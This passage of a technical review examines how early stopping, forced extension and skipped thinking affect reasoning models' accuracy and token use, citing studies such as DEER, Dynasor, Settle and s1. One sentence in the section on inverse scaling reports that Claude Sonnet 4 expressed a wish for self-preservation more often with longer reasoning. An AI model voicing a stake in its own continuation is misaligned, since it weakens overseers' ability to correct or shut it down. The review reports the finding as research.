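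The detector may have caused part of this loss by stopping some traces before the model had proposed an answer. When Kang and colleagues compared the first and last answers within complete traces, the later thinking added between 1.4 and 3.5 points, depending on the model, and used 17% to 48% of the tokens. That is not much of a gain if tokens are expensive, but it already subtracts the right answers that the models lost. It is consistent with the losses that Guan and colleagues measured, because they compared the end of each trace with its best point, chosen in hindsight, whereas Kang and colleagues compared it with the first answer, which a system could at least try to detect.

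*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found less benefit from checking. Checking after the first answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. The benefit may therefore depend heavily on the model and the questions.

Redundant checks can also be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Accuracy was about 4 points higher with the longest traces than with the shortest. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, with later corrections adding only 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the repeated checks showed the models several ways of solving the same problem.

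## Can a system tell when to stop the thinking?

The convergence point is known only in hindsight, so a system that saves tokens by stopping early has to estimate it. The probes described earlier estimate it from the model's activations. DEER and Dynasor, two widely tested early-exit methods, need only the model's answers and their probabilities. Settle trains the model to decide for itself when to stop.

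### DEER: stopping on a confident answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) introduced DEER in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. The program waits until the model writes "Wait", which often marks the end of one line of thought. It replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer. The confidence in a trial answer of n tokens is

C = (1/n) Σ max P(token i),

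the probability of the likeliest token at each position, averaged over the answer. If C exceeds 0.95, the program inserts the end-of-think marker and the model writes its response. Otherwise the program discards the trial answer, puts "Wait" back and lets the thinking continue.

In the baker's trace, the only "Wait" comes after the model has calculated 73. The model checks its multiplication if the trial answer has a confidence of 0.90, but not if the confidence is 0.98.

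On MATH-500, thresholds between 0.94 and 0.97 gave similar results, while 0.9 saved only a little more text and lowered accuracy considerably. Averaging works less well for computer programs, because a long program contains many predictable tokens that hide the few doubtful ones. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.97 for programs.

Across four distilled R1 models, DEER shortened the output by 31% to 43% on average and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The 2026 version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* covers 11 models and ten benchmarks, and reports traces 19% to 80% shorter and accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.0%.

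Some of the original gain probably came from runs that never produced a usable answer. With full thinking, the smallest model scored 5.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Yang and colleagues also show a run in which the model kept rechecking its work and never gave a final answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, reran DEER on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model and found no gain in average accuracy over five benchmarks, which was 58.0% with full thinking and 57.9% with DEER.

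The trial answers also use tokens, which the original lengths don't include. When Min and colleagues counted them, DEER saved about 22% of tokens on two models but used 31% more than full thinking on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. On GPQA-Diamond, that model used about four times as many tokens as with full thinking. Brown and colleagues measured time instead, running Qwen3-4B on 100 mathematics problems. With one problem at a time, DEER cut the total from 2,000 seconds to 1,341, but in batches of 32 it raised the total from 324 seconds to 521. A busy service normally processes requests in batches, so DEER could slow it down while saving tokens.

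Confidence alone is a poor signal in some models. Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident, so DEER stops their thinking only if they also write the end-of-think marker themselves after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500 and found that the marker gave higher accuracy than the confidence score.

### Dynasor: stopping when answers agree

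*Efficiently Serving LLM Reasoning Programs with Certaindex* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) presented Dynasor, a system that shares computing power among many reasoning requests. *Reasoning Without Self-Doubt* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) presented a version for single traces. This version interrupts the model at regular intervals, such as every 32, 64 or 128 tokens, and adds "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the start of a final answer. If the model follows its answer with a word like "wait" or "hmm", the program ignores that answer. It stops the thinking once several answers in a row agree.

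Hao AI Lab, which developed the method, reports savings of up to 29% with accuracy comparable to full thinking. On the full DeepSeek-R1, the method saved 12% on AIME and 24% on AMC, an easier competition. The developers tried many intervals and many required numbers of matching answers, and set different accuracy targets for different model sizes. The 29% therefore reflects a well-chosen setting, and a user with new problems would not know in advance which setting to choose.

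*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) applied the default setting, which requires three matching answers, to saved traces from Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1. This cut token use by 77% to 90% but lowered accuracy by 56 to 70 points. Min and colleagues found smaller losses, averaging 2 to 12 points on three models. The model that lost 12 points used 37% fewer tokens, but the other two saved almost nothing or used slightly more tokens than before.

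Mo and colleagues then looked for a better setting by testing 3,520 agreement rules, which differed in how many recent answers to compare (from 1 to 30), what share of them had to match, how often to ask for an answer and how much thinking to require first. They had set three standards in advance: saving at least 10% of tokens with a loss of at most 1 point, 20% with at most 2 points, or 30% with at most 3.5. None of the agreement rules met any of these standards, but DEER met all three. Its most conservative setting saved 28% of tokens and lost 0.33 points.

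The contrast is real but smaller than it looks. Mo and colleagues gave each combination of model, benchmark and random seed equal weight, so six AIME problems counted as much as 100 from MATH-500. When they weighted all problems equally, the best agreement rule within the 1-point limit saved 9.1%, just short of the standard. They also used a variant of DEER that submits the trial answer itself. In a closer reproduction of the original method, the distilled R1 lost 4.8 points.

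### Confident, consistent and wrong

The correct answer to one MATH-500 problem in the same study is 46. Mo and colleagues asked the distilled R1 for its answer every 64 tokens, and it gave 37 ten times in a row. A rule that ends the thinking after three matching answers would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37. The model reached 46 when it was allowed to continue.

Ten matching answers from one line of reasoning are much weaker evidence than ten matching answers from separate attempts. Each forced answer continues from the same text as the one before, plus 64 more tokens, so a mistake early in that text can affect them all.

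The repeated answer may not be one the model had settled on. At each cut, Mo and colleagues asked the model for its answer in two different wordings. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the trace and 16% of the time in the final third. They also examined 134 wrong stops by hand. In 57% of them, the model had not yet reached a conclusion and gave an intermediate number or a guess. Another 19% came from the format of the question, and in only 25% had the model settled on a wrong answer. The rule that produced these stops required little agreement, which probably raised the share of unfinished answers.

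Requiring more agreement helps, but the savings disappear. The table covers rules that ask for an answer every 128 tokens.

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model later changed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

When 12 matching answers were required to stop, 216 stops returned an answer that the model would later have changed. The model would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of these cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 16, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 45. Mo and colleagues point out that 93% of the traces ended correctly, so stopping early could lose far more right answers than it could gain, but 155 is still a lot of corrections to lose.

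High confidence can be just as misleading. Suppose the model had miscalculated 14 × 12 as 158 in the baker's trace. By the time it wrote "Wait", the trace would already contain 158 − 95 = 63, and the model could give 63 with high confidence because it follows from that text. DEER would then cut off the check that might have found the mistake. When Carlon and colleagues stopped models early on multiple-choice questions, the models often assigned most of the probability to their chosen option when it was wrong.

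Min and colleagues try to reduce this risk by waiting until the thinking starts to repeat itself. In PUMA, their method, a small separate model compares each step with the one before. The program generates a trial answer only when a step adds little, and it stops the thinking only if that answer has a confidence above 0.98 and matches the next trial answer. Across five models, PUMA saved 26% of tokens on average and preserved accuracy. When they removed the repetition test for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, the saving rose from 36% to 46%, but accuracy fell by 4.1 points. The repetition test makes premature stops less likely, but a model that keeps repeating the same mistake could still pass it.

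### Settle: training the model to stop

Brown and colleagues use hindsight during training so that the model can work without it later. For *Settle*, they sampled 1,000 traces from Qwen3-4B, 20 for each of 50 problems, and forced an answer at up to 40 places in each trace. They labelled a place "continue" if it came before the convergence point and "stop" otherwise. In the trace whose answer went from 107 to 106 and back, 107 first appeared after 1,235 tokens, but the "stop" labels begin at 1,573.

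They then trained the model to make the end-of-think marker more likely at "stop" places and less likely at "continue" places. If p is the probability of the marker at a labelled place, and y is 1 for "stop" and 0 for "continue", training minimizes

L = −Σ [w·y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)] + λ·D.

A larger w puts more pressure on the model to stop. D measures how far the model's predictions everywhere else have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the penalty for that change. Without the penalty, the trained model mostly repeated end markers or gave no final answer, and its accuracy was 0.03%. With λ = 0.2 and w = 0.10, one training run took about 56 minutes on a single processor.

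The trained model needs no threshold or trial answers. It generates text as usual and stops thinking when it produces the marker. The table compares the methods on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B. Each output was limited to 16,384 tokens unless the table gives a lower limit, and the model had to answer at once when it reached the limit. The token counts include DEER's trial answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
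|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 95.2% | 4,829 |
| DEER, default setting | 94.8% | 3,653 |
| DEER, more frequent checks | 94.8% | 3,153 |
| Settle | 94.7% | 2,904 |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 87.7% | 3,115 |

Settle used 40% fewer tokens and scored half a point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Lowering the token limit did much worse because it cuts off long solutions whether or not they have settled. A model trained on the same traces, cut at their first stable answer, used as few tokens as a more aggressive version of Settle but scored 87.5%, compared with 93.6% for that version.

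Settle seems to have learned something about whether an answer will last, beyond what can be predicted from the length of the trace. Brown and colleagues compared pairs of cuts with the same number of tokens. Both cuts in a pair had a correct current answer, but only one of the answers lasted. The trained model gave the end marker a higher probability at the lasting answer in about 70% of pairs, while the original model did no better than chance.

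The method deliberately teaches the model to stop on some wrong answers. Of the 40,000 labelled places, 689 had a consistently wrong answer and the label "stop", because more thinking in that trace used tokens without correcting the answer. Changing those labels to "continue" barely changed the results. A bigger concern is that 46% of the training traces hit a limit of 8,192 tokens. An answer that looked permanent in those traces might have changed with a higher limit.

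Results varied more on other tasks. Settle saved 13% of tokens on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy, but on Minerva, another set of quantitative problems, it saved 49% and lost 3.7 points. On a set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 80.5%. Reducing w to 0.025 limited that loss to about one point, but that setting saved only 8% of tokens on AMC problems.

Other learned rules have the same difficulty with new tasks. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared a learned rule with a fixed token budget. They adjusted both so that stopping early would lose the right answer on at most 5% of questions. On open-ended mathematics with Qwen3 models, the learned rule's token savings were 10 to 17 percentage points higher, but neither approach was better on every task. When they adjusted a rule for one task and used it on another, it exceeded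 its permitted risk in 18 of 44 task pairs. Readjusting it on the new task solved the problem.

### How a token limit changes the gain

Brown and colleagues also calculated how well ideal stopping would do on saved traces. They stopped each trace at the first correct answer that stayed correct at every later cut. If there was none, they used the answer at the end of the trace, forcing one if the model had reached its length limit.

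| Model and token limit | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, ideal stopping | Tokens, full trace | Tokens, ideal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 8,192 | 85.6% | 94.4% | 4,151 | 1,704 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,192 | 82.0% | 93.2% | 4,396 | 1,776 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, 8,192 | 90.0% | 93.0% | 2,937 | 1,535 |
| Qwen3-4B, 16,384 | 94.0% | 95.4% | 4,809 | 2,065 |

Doubling the limit cuts Qwen3-4B's gain from 8.8 points to 1.4. Nearly all of the gain must come from traces that reached the limit before the model gave its answer, because this version of ideal stopping counts an answer only if it is still correct at the end of the trace. The larger gain is therefore not evidence that long thinking turns right answers into wrong ones. The ideal early exit that Guan and colleagues calculated can also recover correct answers that the model later abandons.

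Separate runs support this. When Brown and colleagues demanded an answer from every output that had reached the limit, Qwen3-4B scored 92.9% with the smaller limit and 95.2% with the larger one, close to the ideal figures. Ideal stopping would still save a lot of computation on this benchmark, since it reduces tokens by 59% with the smaller limit and 57% with the larger one. But most of its apparent gain in accuracy is available without stopping early.

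The same issue affects the score for Settle. Under the larger limit, its accuracy is half a point higher than the original model's if unfinished outputs count as wrong, but half a point lower if the model has to give an answer for every unfinished output.

### Does asking for brevity bring the answer forward?

A developer can also ask the model to be brief. A shorter trace might mean that the model reached its answer sooner, or only that it stopped sooner. To tell these apart, Carlon and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B on each question with and without an instruction that stated a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. They cut both traces at the same length and compared the answers. If a trace had finished before the cut, they used its normal answer.

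The instruction made typical traces 12% to 17% shorter, but accuracy at equal lengths barely changed. On GPQA-Diamond the differences ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points. On MMLU-Pro they were +2.0, +0.7, −0.9 and +0.1 points at lengths of 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and only the first was clearly above zero. The size of the stated limit also had little effect on trace length. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace on GPQA-Diamond only from 3,741 tokens to 3,925.

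A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, had a clearer effect. At 512 tokens, it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of that gain came from finishing sooner, since the share of runs that had already finished with a correct answer rose from 18% to 32%. But among pairs of runs where neither had finished, accuracy was still 2.7 points higher with the instruction. This comparison excludes questions that either run finished quickly, so the figure may not apply to all questions, but it suggests that the early text was also more useful. By 2,048 tokens, the overall advantage was only 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

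OpenAI's gpt-oss models have an effort setting, so Carlon and colleagues compared finished low- and medium-effort traces with high-effort traces cut at the same length. The lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from the traces being finished, and the differences between unfinished traces were smaller and mixed. High effort could reach a higher accuracy if the model was allowed to finish thinking.

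### What early exit proves about the discarded text

If accuracy stays the same after an early exit, the thinking before the exit was generally enough for the model to produce its answers. The responses still need to be checked, since Koh and colleagues found that some models continue reasoning there. The conclusion also holds only for the traces that the rule stopped. If a rule stops easy problems early and lets hard ones run, unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether the later thinking on the hard ones was needed.

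Opposite changes can also cancel out in the average. When Min and colleagues ran DEER on the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, it solved three fewer problems than full thinking on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025. Chance could explain differences this small, but they show how an average can stay level while individual answers change. In a live run, nobody can tell whether the missing text would have confirmed, corrected or spoiled an answer, because the model never wrote it. Mo and colleagues could count 155 lost corrections only because they applied their rules to complete traces.

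Even that comparison is difficult with Settle, because the trained model writes a new trace instead of shortening the old one. Its success therefore doesn't show which sentences of the original were unnecessary.

Text the model doesn't need for its answer may still be useful to a reader. Min and colleagues had a language model rate the reasoning each method kept, on a scale from 10 to 100. Full traces scored 67.6 for completeness, compared with 64.8 for PUMA, 62.4 for DEER and 57.2 for Dynasor. PUMA's traces also scored higher than the full traces for coherence, at 57.5 against 41.5.

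## Does forcing a model to think longer improve its answers?

The opposite of early exit is to keep a model thinking after it has tried to stop, in the hope that it will find a mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues popularized this in January 2025 with their model s1-32B, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. In later experiments, a few extensions sometimes helped, mostly on easier problems, but many extensions often did harm.

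### Budget forcing in s1

To build their training set, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and mostly kept ones that two ordinary Qwen models had failed to solve. They picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training on the selected 1,000 gave a score of 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.7% for 1,000 random questions and 53.3% for all 59,000.

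Budget forcing then shortens the thinking by inserting the end-of-think marker, or lengthens it by blocking the marker and usually adding "Wait", as in the "raspberry" example. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed three measures for comparing it with other ways of controlling length. Suppose researchers run a model on one benchmark at several lengths, and f(a) is its accuracy when it uses a thinking tokens on average. Then

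control = the share of runs that stay within the set limits,

scaling = the average of [f(b) − f(a)] / (b − a) over all pairs with a < b,

performance = the highest f(a).

On AIME 2024, budget forcing had 100% control, a scaling score of 15 and an accuracy of 56.7%. Stating a token limit in the prompt gave 40% control and a scaling score of −24, because the model couldn't count its own tokens. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total length hardly changed.

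A scaling score can be positive even when extending the thinking doesn't help. Suppose a model scores 20% with 1,000 tokens, 35% with 2,000 and 50% with 4,000, where it normally stops. Forced to continue to 8,000 tokens, it still scores 50%. The scaling score, which is the average slope over the six pairs of points, is about 6.5 points per thousand tokens, but only because cutting the thinking short lowered accuracy.

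### Two more problems out of 30

The published percentages for s1-32B correspond to these numbers of correct answers.

| Setting | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 (of 500) | GPQA-Diamond (of 198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget forcing | 15 | 463 | 112 |
| Upper limit of about 30,000 tokens | 15 | 465 | 114 |
| Two extensions with "Wait" | 16 | 465 | 118 |
| Best reported score | 17 | 465 | 118 |

The small gain on MATH-500 (92.6% to 93.0%) seems to come entirely from the upper limit, which makes the model give its best guess when it is stuck in a loop. The score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 56.6% to 59.6%, and the limit accounts for two of the six extra correct answers.

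The 6.7-point gain on AIME amounts to two problems out of 30. The 56.7% score is also the best of several lengths tried on the same problems, which makes a lucky result more likely. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated no margin of error for it, but they did for the difference between training on 1,000 questions and on all 59,000. That difference was 3.3 points on AIME, with a 95% interval from −13 to +20. With an interval that wide, a 6.7-point gain could easily be chance too.

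The choice of word made little difference on AIME. Two extensions with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word left the score at 15 problems, one fewer than with "Wait". But extending without a word lowered the other two scores, to 90.2% on MATH-500 and 55.1% on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy on AIME levelled off at six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

These scores are now out of date. At the time, 56.7% was higher than the score of OpenAI's o1-preview (44.6%) but well below those of the full o1 (74.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (79.8%).

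*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examined cutting and extending separately and attributed most of s1-32B's scaling curve to cutting. Qwen models with no training on long traces produced a similar curve when Wu limited their output. In the published AIME outputs of s1-32B, the score stayed fairly steady over the first four extensions, but the model did not always solve the same problems. With one "Wait" it solved one problem but missed another, and with two it solved the second but missed the first. After the fourth extension the score fluctuated because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem.

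### Extending other models

Much longer extensions gave worse results. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made five models continue their reasoning 40 times on each of 90 AIME problems. Each time, they removed the final answer and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model assigned the higher probability. The accuracy of QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 fell steadily. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions improved at first and then fluctuated, as did LIMO, which, like s1-32B, was trained on a small set of example traces. Corrections levelled off after about ten extensions.

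All five models turned a wrong answer into a right one in fewer than 10% of cases. The 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time. QwQ did so only 32% of the time, so it must mostly have exchanged one wrong answer for another.

Wu also tested the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 on AIME 2024. It scored 77.8% whether Wu added "Wait" once, twice or not at all. The first "Wait" left the answer unchanged in 98.9% of cases, and more than half of the replies to the second repeated the previous reply word for word. But Wu added the word after a complete response and sent the whole conversation back to the model. Having the model review finished work this way may not have the same effect as blocking the end-of-thinking marker while it is still thinking.

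Extension works better on easier problems. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) replaced the end-of-think marker with a new token. They started with the list of numbers that represents "Wait" inside the model and adjusted it by reinforcement learning so that the new token would lead to more correct answers. They left the rest of the model unchanged. The table compares the new token with "Wait" on three distilled R1 models, using up to three extensions and at most 9,216 tokens of thinking.

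| Model and benchmark | No extension | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

These figures are more reliable than those for s1-32B, because Ringel and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and six to each GSM8K problem. In one GSM8K example, a farm produces 252 eggs a day and sells them at $2 a dozen. The 1.5-billion-parameter model first calculated weekly sales of $7,938, but after the learned token it started again and reached the correct answer, $294.

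The two Qwen models gained almost nothing on AIME. This may be due more to the token limit than to extension itself. AIME traces are long, and many would have reached the limit of 9,216 tokens before the model tried to stop, leaving the program no room to extend them.

More explicit instructions didn't help. "Critique your previous step and try again" lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score to 76.1%.

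The grading method can reverse the result. Ringel and colleagues first used an automatic check that accepted only answers in a box. "Wait" lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9% under that check. When a language model also examined the answers that the check couldn't read, "Wait" raised the score from 78.1% to 80.1%. The strict score had fallen because the model boxed its answer less often after thinking longer. Much of the learned token's apparent advantage also came from formatting. Its gain over the original model was 14.8 points with the strict check alone and 5.6 points when the language model was added.

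Training can also prepare the whole model for longer thinking. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divided each trace into episodes, separated by phrases such as "Wait". They added a reward for progress to the usual reward for a correct final answer. Progress was how much an episode changed the probability that the model would answer correctly if made to stop and answer. They then tested the trained models by extending their thinking 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 times, by up to 2,048 tokens each time, and rotated the added phrase to avoid loops.

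The 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 trained for progress did better than the comparison models with two, four and six extensions, but its accuracy dipped at eight. The accuracy of a version trained only on correct answers fell throughout. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for progress started with a higher score than the other versions, but all of them responded to extension in much the same way. Qu and colleagues report lower "regret" for their method at every extended length. Regret is the average shortfall from perfect accuracy over the whole token budget, so a model that starts ahead can keep its lead on this measure even if the extensions add nothing.

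### Does extra thinking only add randomness?

Forcing a model to think longer can first raise its accuracy and then lower it. In the clearest case, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, repeatedly added "Wait" to extend the thinking of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1. The model scored 82.2% on GSM8K with its normal thinking, which averaged 385 tokens. Accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. They found the same pattern with two other small distilled models and on two other sets of mathematics problems. In a separate test, they held every trace to an exact length between 256 and 16,384 tokens, adding "Wait" to any trace that ended too soon. Accuracy declined as the required length grew.

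They argue that the early rise is an illusion. In their view, "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, and some of the new answers happen to be right. They illustrate this with answers on a number line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with spread σ, centred at a distance d from the best answer. The reward is also a bell curve, with width s, so a near miss earns something. The average reward is

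E = 1/√(2π(σ² + s²)) · exp(−d² / (2(σ² + s²))).

As σ grows, more answers land near the target, which raises the exponential part, but more also land far away, which lowers the fraction in front. For s = 1, the table compares a model whose answers centre 3 units from the target with one whose answers centre on it.

| Spread of answers (σ) | Average reward, centred 3 units away | Average reward, centred on target |
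|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.126 |
| 6 | 0.058 | 0.066 |

As the spread grows, the reward in the middle column rises eightfold and then falls, although the model's typical answer gets no better. In the last column, the reward only falls. More spread raises the reward only while d² is greater than σ² + s², so the model's typical answer has to be well off target.

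This explanation fits the shape of the results, but it suits mathematics problems poorly. A wrong answer to a GSM8K problem gets no credit for being close, and randomly changing a wrong number will seldom make it right. The distilled model was initially right 82% of the time, so more spread in its answers should have hurt accuracy on most questions. To reach 87.3%, it had to correct more than a quarter of its wrong answers, even if no right answers became wrong. Randomness could do that only if the right answer was often a close second choice. Real corrections, like the one in the egg problem, are at least as likely an explanation.

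For direct evidence, Ghosal and colleagues measured entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the model's sampled answers. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and, with base-2 logarithms, 3 if it chooses evenly among eight. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%.

An average entropy of 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that accuracy. If 78% of answers are correct, the other 22% would have to be spread over more than a thousand equally likely wrong answers per question if entropy is measured in bits, and far more if it is measured with natural logarithms. The measure probably also includes differences in how the model words its response. The model's output did become more variable, but it isn't clear how much of the increase was in the answers.

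### Several short attempts for the same cost

A model can also use the same number of tokens to make separate attempts and return the most common answer. On GSM8K, Ghosal and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16,000 thinking tokens per problem, enough for some 40 attempts of normal length. Returning the most common answer raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal attempt, whereas using the tokens for one extended trace lowered it by 11.8.

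Voting works because independent mistakes tend to differ. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question, a majority vote over 41 independent attempts will be right about 90% of the time. Extending a trace doesn't give the model an independent attempt, since everything after a "Wait" continues from text that may already contain the mistake. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes voting more likely to select that answer.

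Larger models also benefited from voting. Zeng and colleagues found that on AIME, voting over 16 attempts instead of two raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 from 59.8% to 72.9%, and that of QwQ from 41.8% to 51.3%. (A vote between two attempts is no better than a single attempt.) They also point out that a token takes more computation to generate late in a long trace, because the model has more earlier text to attend to, so comparing methods at equal token counts understates the computation that extension uses.

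These comparisons show that voting is a better use of spare tokens than extended thinking, but they don't isolate the effect of length, because they use voting only without extended thinking. A fairer test would also take a vote over several extended traces.

### Length that a user requests or a model chooses

Adding "Wait" where a model would otherwise stop thinking forces it to continue. A model can also write a long trace because a user asks for one, or because it has learned to do so on similar problems.

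Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, under two conditions. In the "controlled" condition, they requested different amounts of thinking, either by putting phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget in the prompt or by using the model's own effort settings. In the "natural" condition, they left the model to decide how long to think, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

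In Gema and colleagues' simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it thought for longer, in both conditions. When the irrelevant material was Python code, asking for more thinking lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to about 80%, while o3's improved. Longer thinking did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to find failures, so the results show that requested thinking can do harm, but not that it usually does. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a wish for self-preservation more often when it reasoned for longer.

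The controlled condition is better evidence about cause and effect because the researchers decide which responses should be longer. In the natural condition, a response may be long because the model is struggling. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of its shortest natural responses and 30% of its longest, but its accuracy showed no such drop when the researchers varied the requested length. R1 probably wrote longer responses when it got distracted. On logic-grid puzzles, several models became more accurate when asked to think more, yet most models were less accurate in their longer natural responses.

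Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled five solutions to each problem. The longest solutions were about twice as long as the shortest but no more accurate, and the correct solutions to a problem were on average shorter than the incorrect ones. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled s1-32B repeatedly until a trace was shorter than a set limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suggest that short traces come from runs that took a correct approach from the start, and long ones from runs that made mistakes and had to backtrack. If so, stopping the long runs early would not have corrected their answers.

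Extra thinking also does little for questions that depend on recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, and found that more thinking consistently improved accuracy only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini also gave more false answers as it thought longer, probably because it attempted questions it would otherwise have declined. GPT-5-mini gave more false answers too. The limited gains in accuracy fit the finding that answers to factual questions usually settle almost at once.

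### Why a failed extension says little about other long thinking

Forced thinking begins after the model has done the work it was going to do. Let a be its accuracy at that point, c the chance that an extension corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The extension changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ah.

If a model is right 80% of the time and extending its thinking corrects 10% of the wrong answers, accuracy rises by 2 points. That gain disappears if the extension also makes 2.5% of the right answers wrong. At 90% accuracy and the same correction rate, 1.1% is enough. The extension is also likely to correct only a small share of the remaining mistakes, because the model's own checks already missed them. Extending the thinking can therefore fail to raise accuracy even when every check the model made before stopping was worthwhile.

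The cutting experiments support this. Wu found that s1-32B became less accurate when it had to answer early enough, although it could often manage with a third of its normal output. The same model can need much of the thinking it chooses to do but gain nothing from being made to think longer.

How the experimenter forces the continuation also matters. A finished conclusion followed by an inserted "Wait" may be unlike anything in the model's training, which could explain some of the loops and repeated solutions. When Ringel and colleagues changed only the inserted token, the Llama model's score on GSM8K rose from 84.9% with "Wait" to 93.8%. A poor result with "Wait" therefore doesn't show that further thinking would be useless.

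Forced extensions also don't test what happens when training teaches a model to think for longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and output length rose together during reinforcement learning, but as Wu points out, the model itself was improving, so the extra length need not have caused the gain. When Qu and colleagues trained models on AIME problems, output length mostly fluctuated around 5,000 tokens. They also cite another model, DeepScaleR, whose accuracy rose early in training while its outputs got shorter.

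The Llama model's gain on GSM8K when forced to think longer suggests that it was stopping too soon on easy problems. A model that already stops at a better point might not gain from this.

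## What happens when the thinking is skipped?

Empty thinking removes the whole trace, not just the end as early exit does, so it is the most direct test of whether a model needs its trace. Skipping the thinking usually reduces accuracy only a little on easy problems and much more on hard ones. But the model can still reason in its response, and often does, so a good score with an empty trace doesn't mean that the model could do without written reasoning.

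### Ways to leave the trace empty

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, put one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," between the start-of-think and end-of-think markers. Other experimenters put only line breaks there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, put the end marker immediately after the start marker.

None of these methods restricts the response. Given an empty trace for the baker's problem, a model would probably write "14 × 12 = 168, and 168 − 95 = 73, so 73 rolls are left". The arithmetic from the original trace would then appear after the end-of-think marker. To remove the written reasoning entirely, an experimenter also has to make the model answer with only "73".

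Developers train hybrid models to work both with and without thinking, using the same weights. A survey by Zhu and Li (2025), *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron as examples. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B judged the reliability of sources with thinking on and off. In both modes, specious numbers swayed the models' judgments about as much as plausible ones did.

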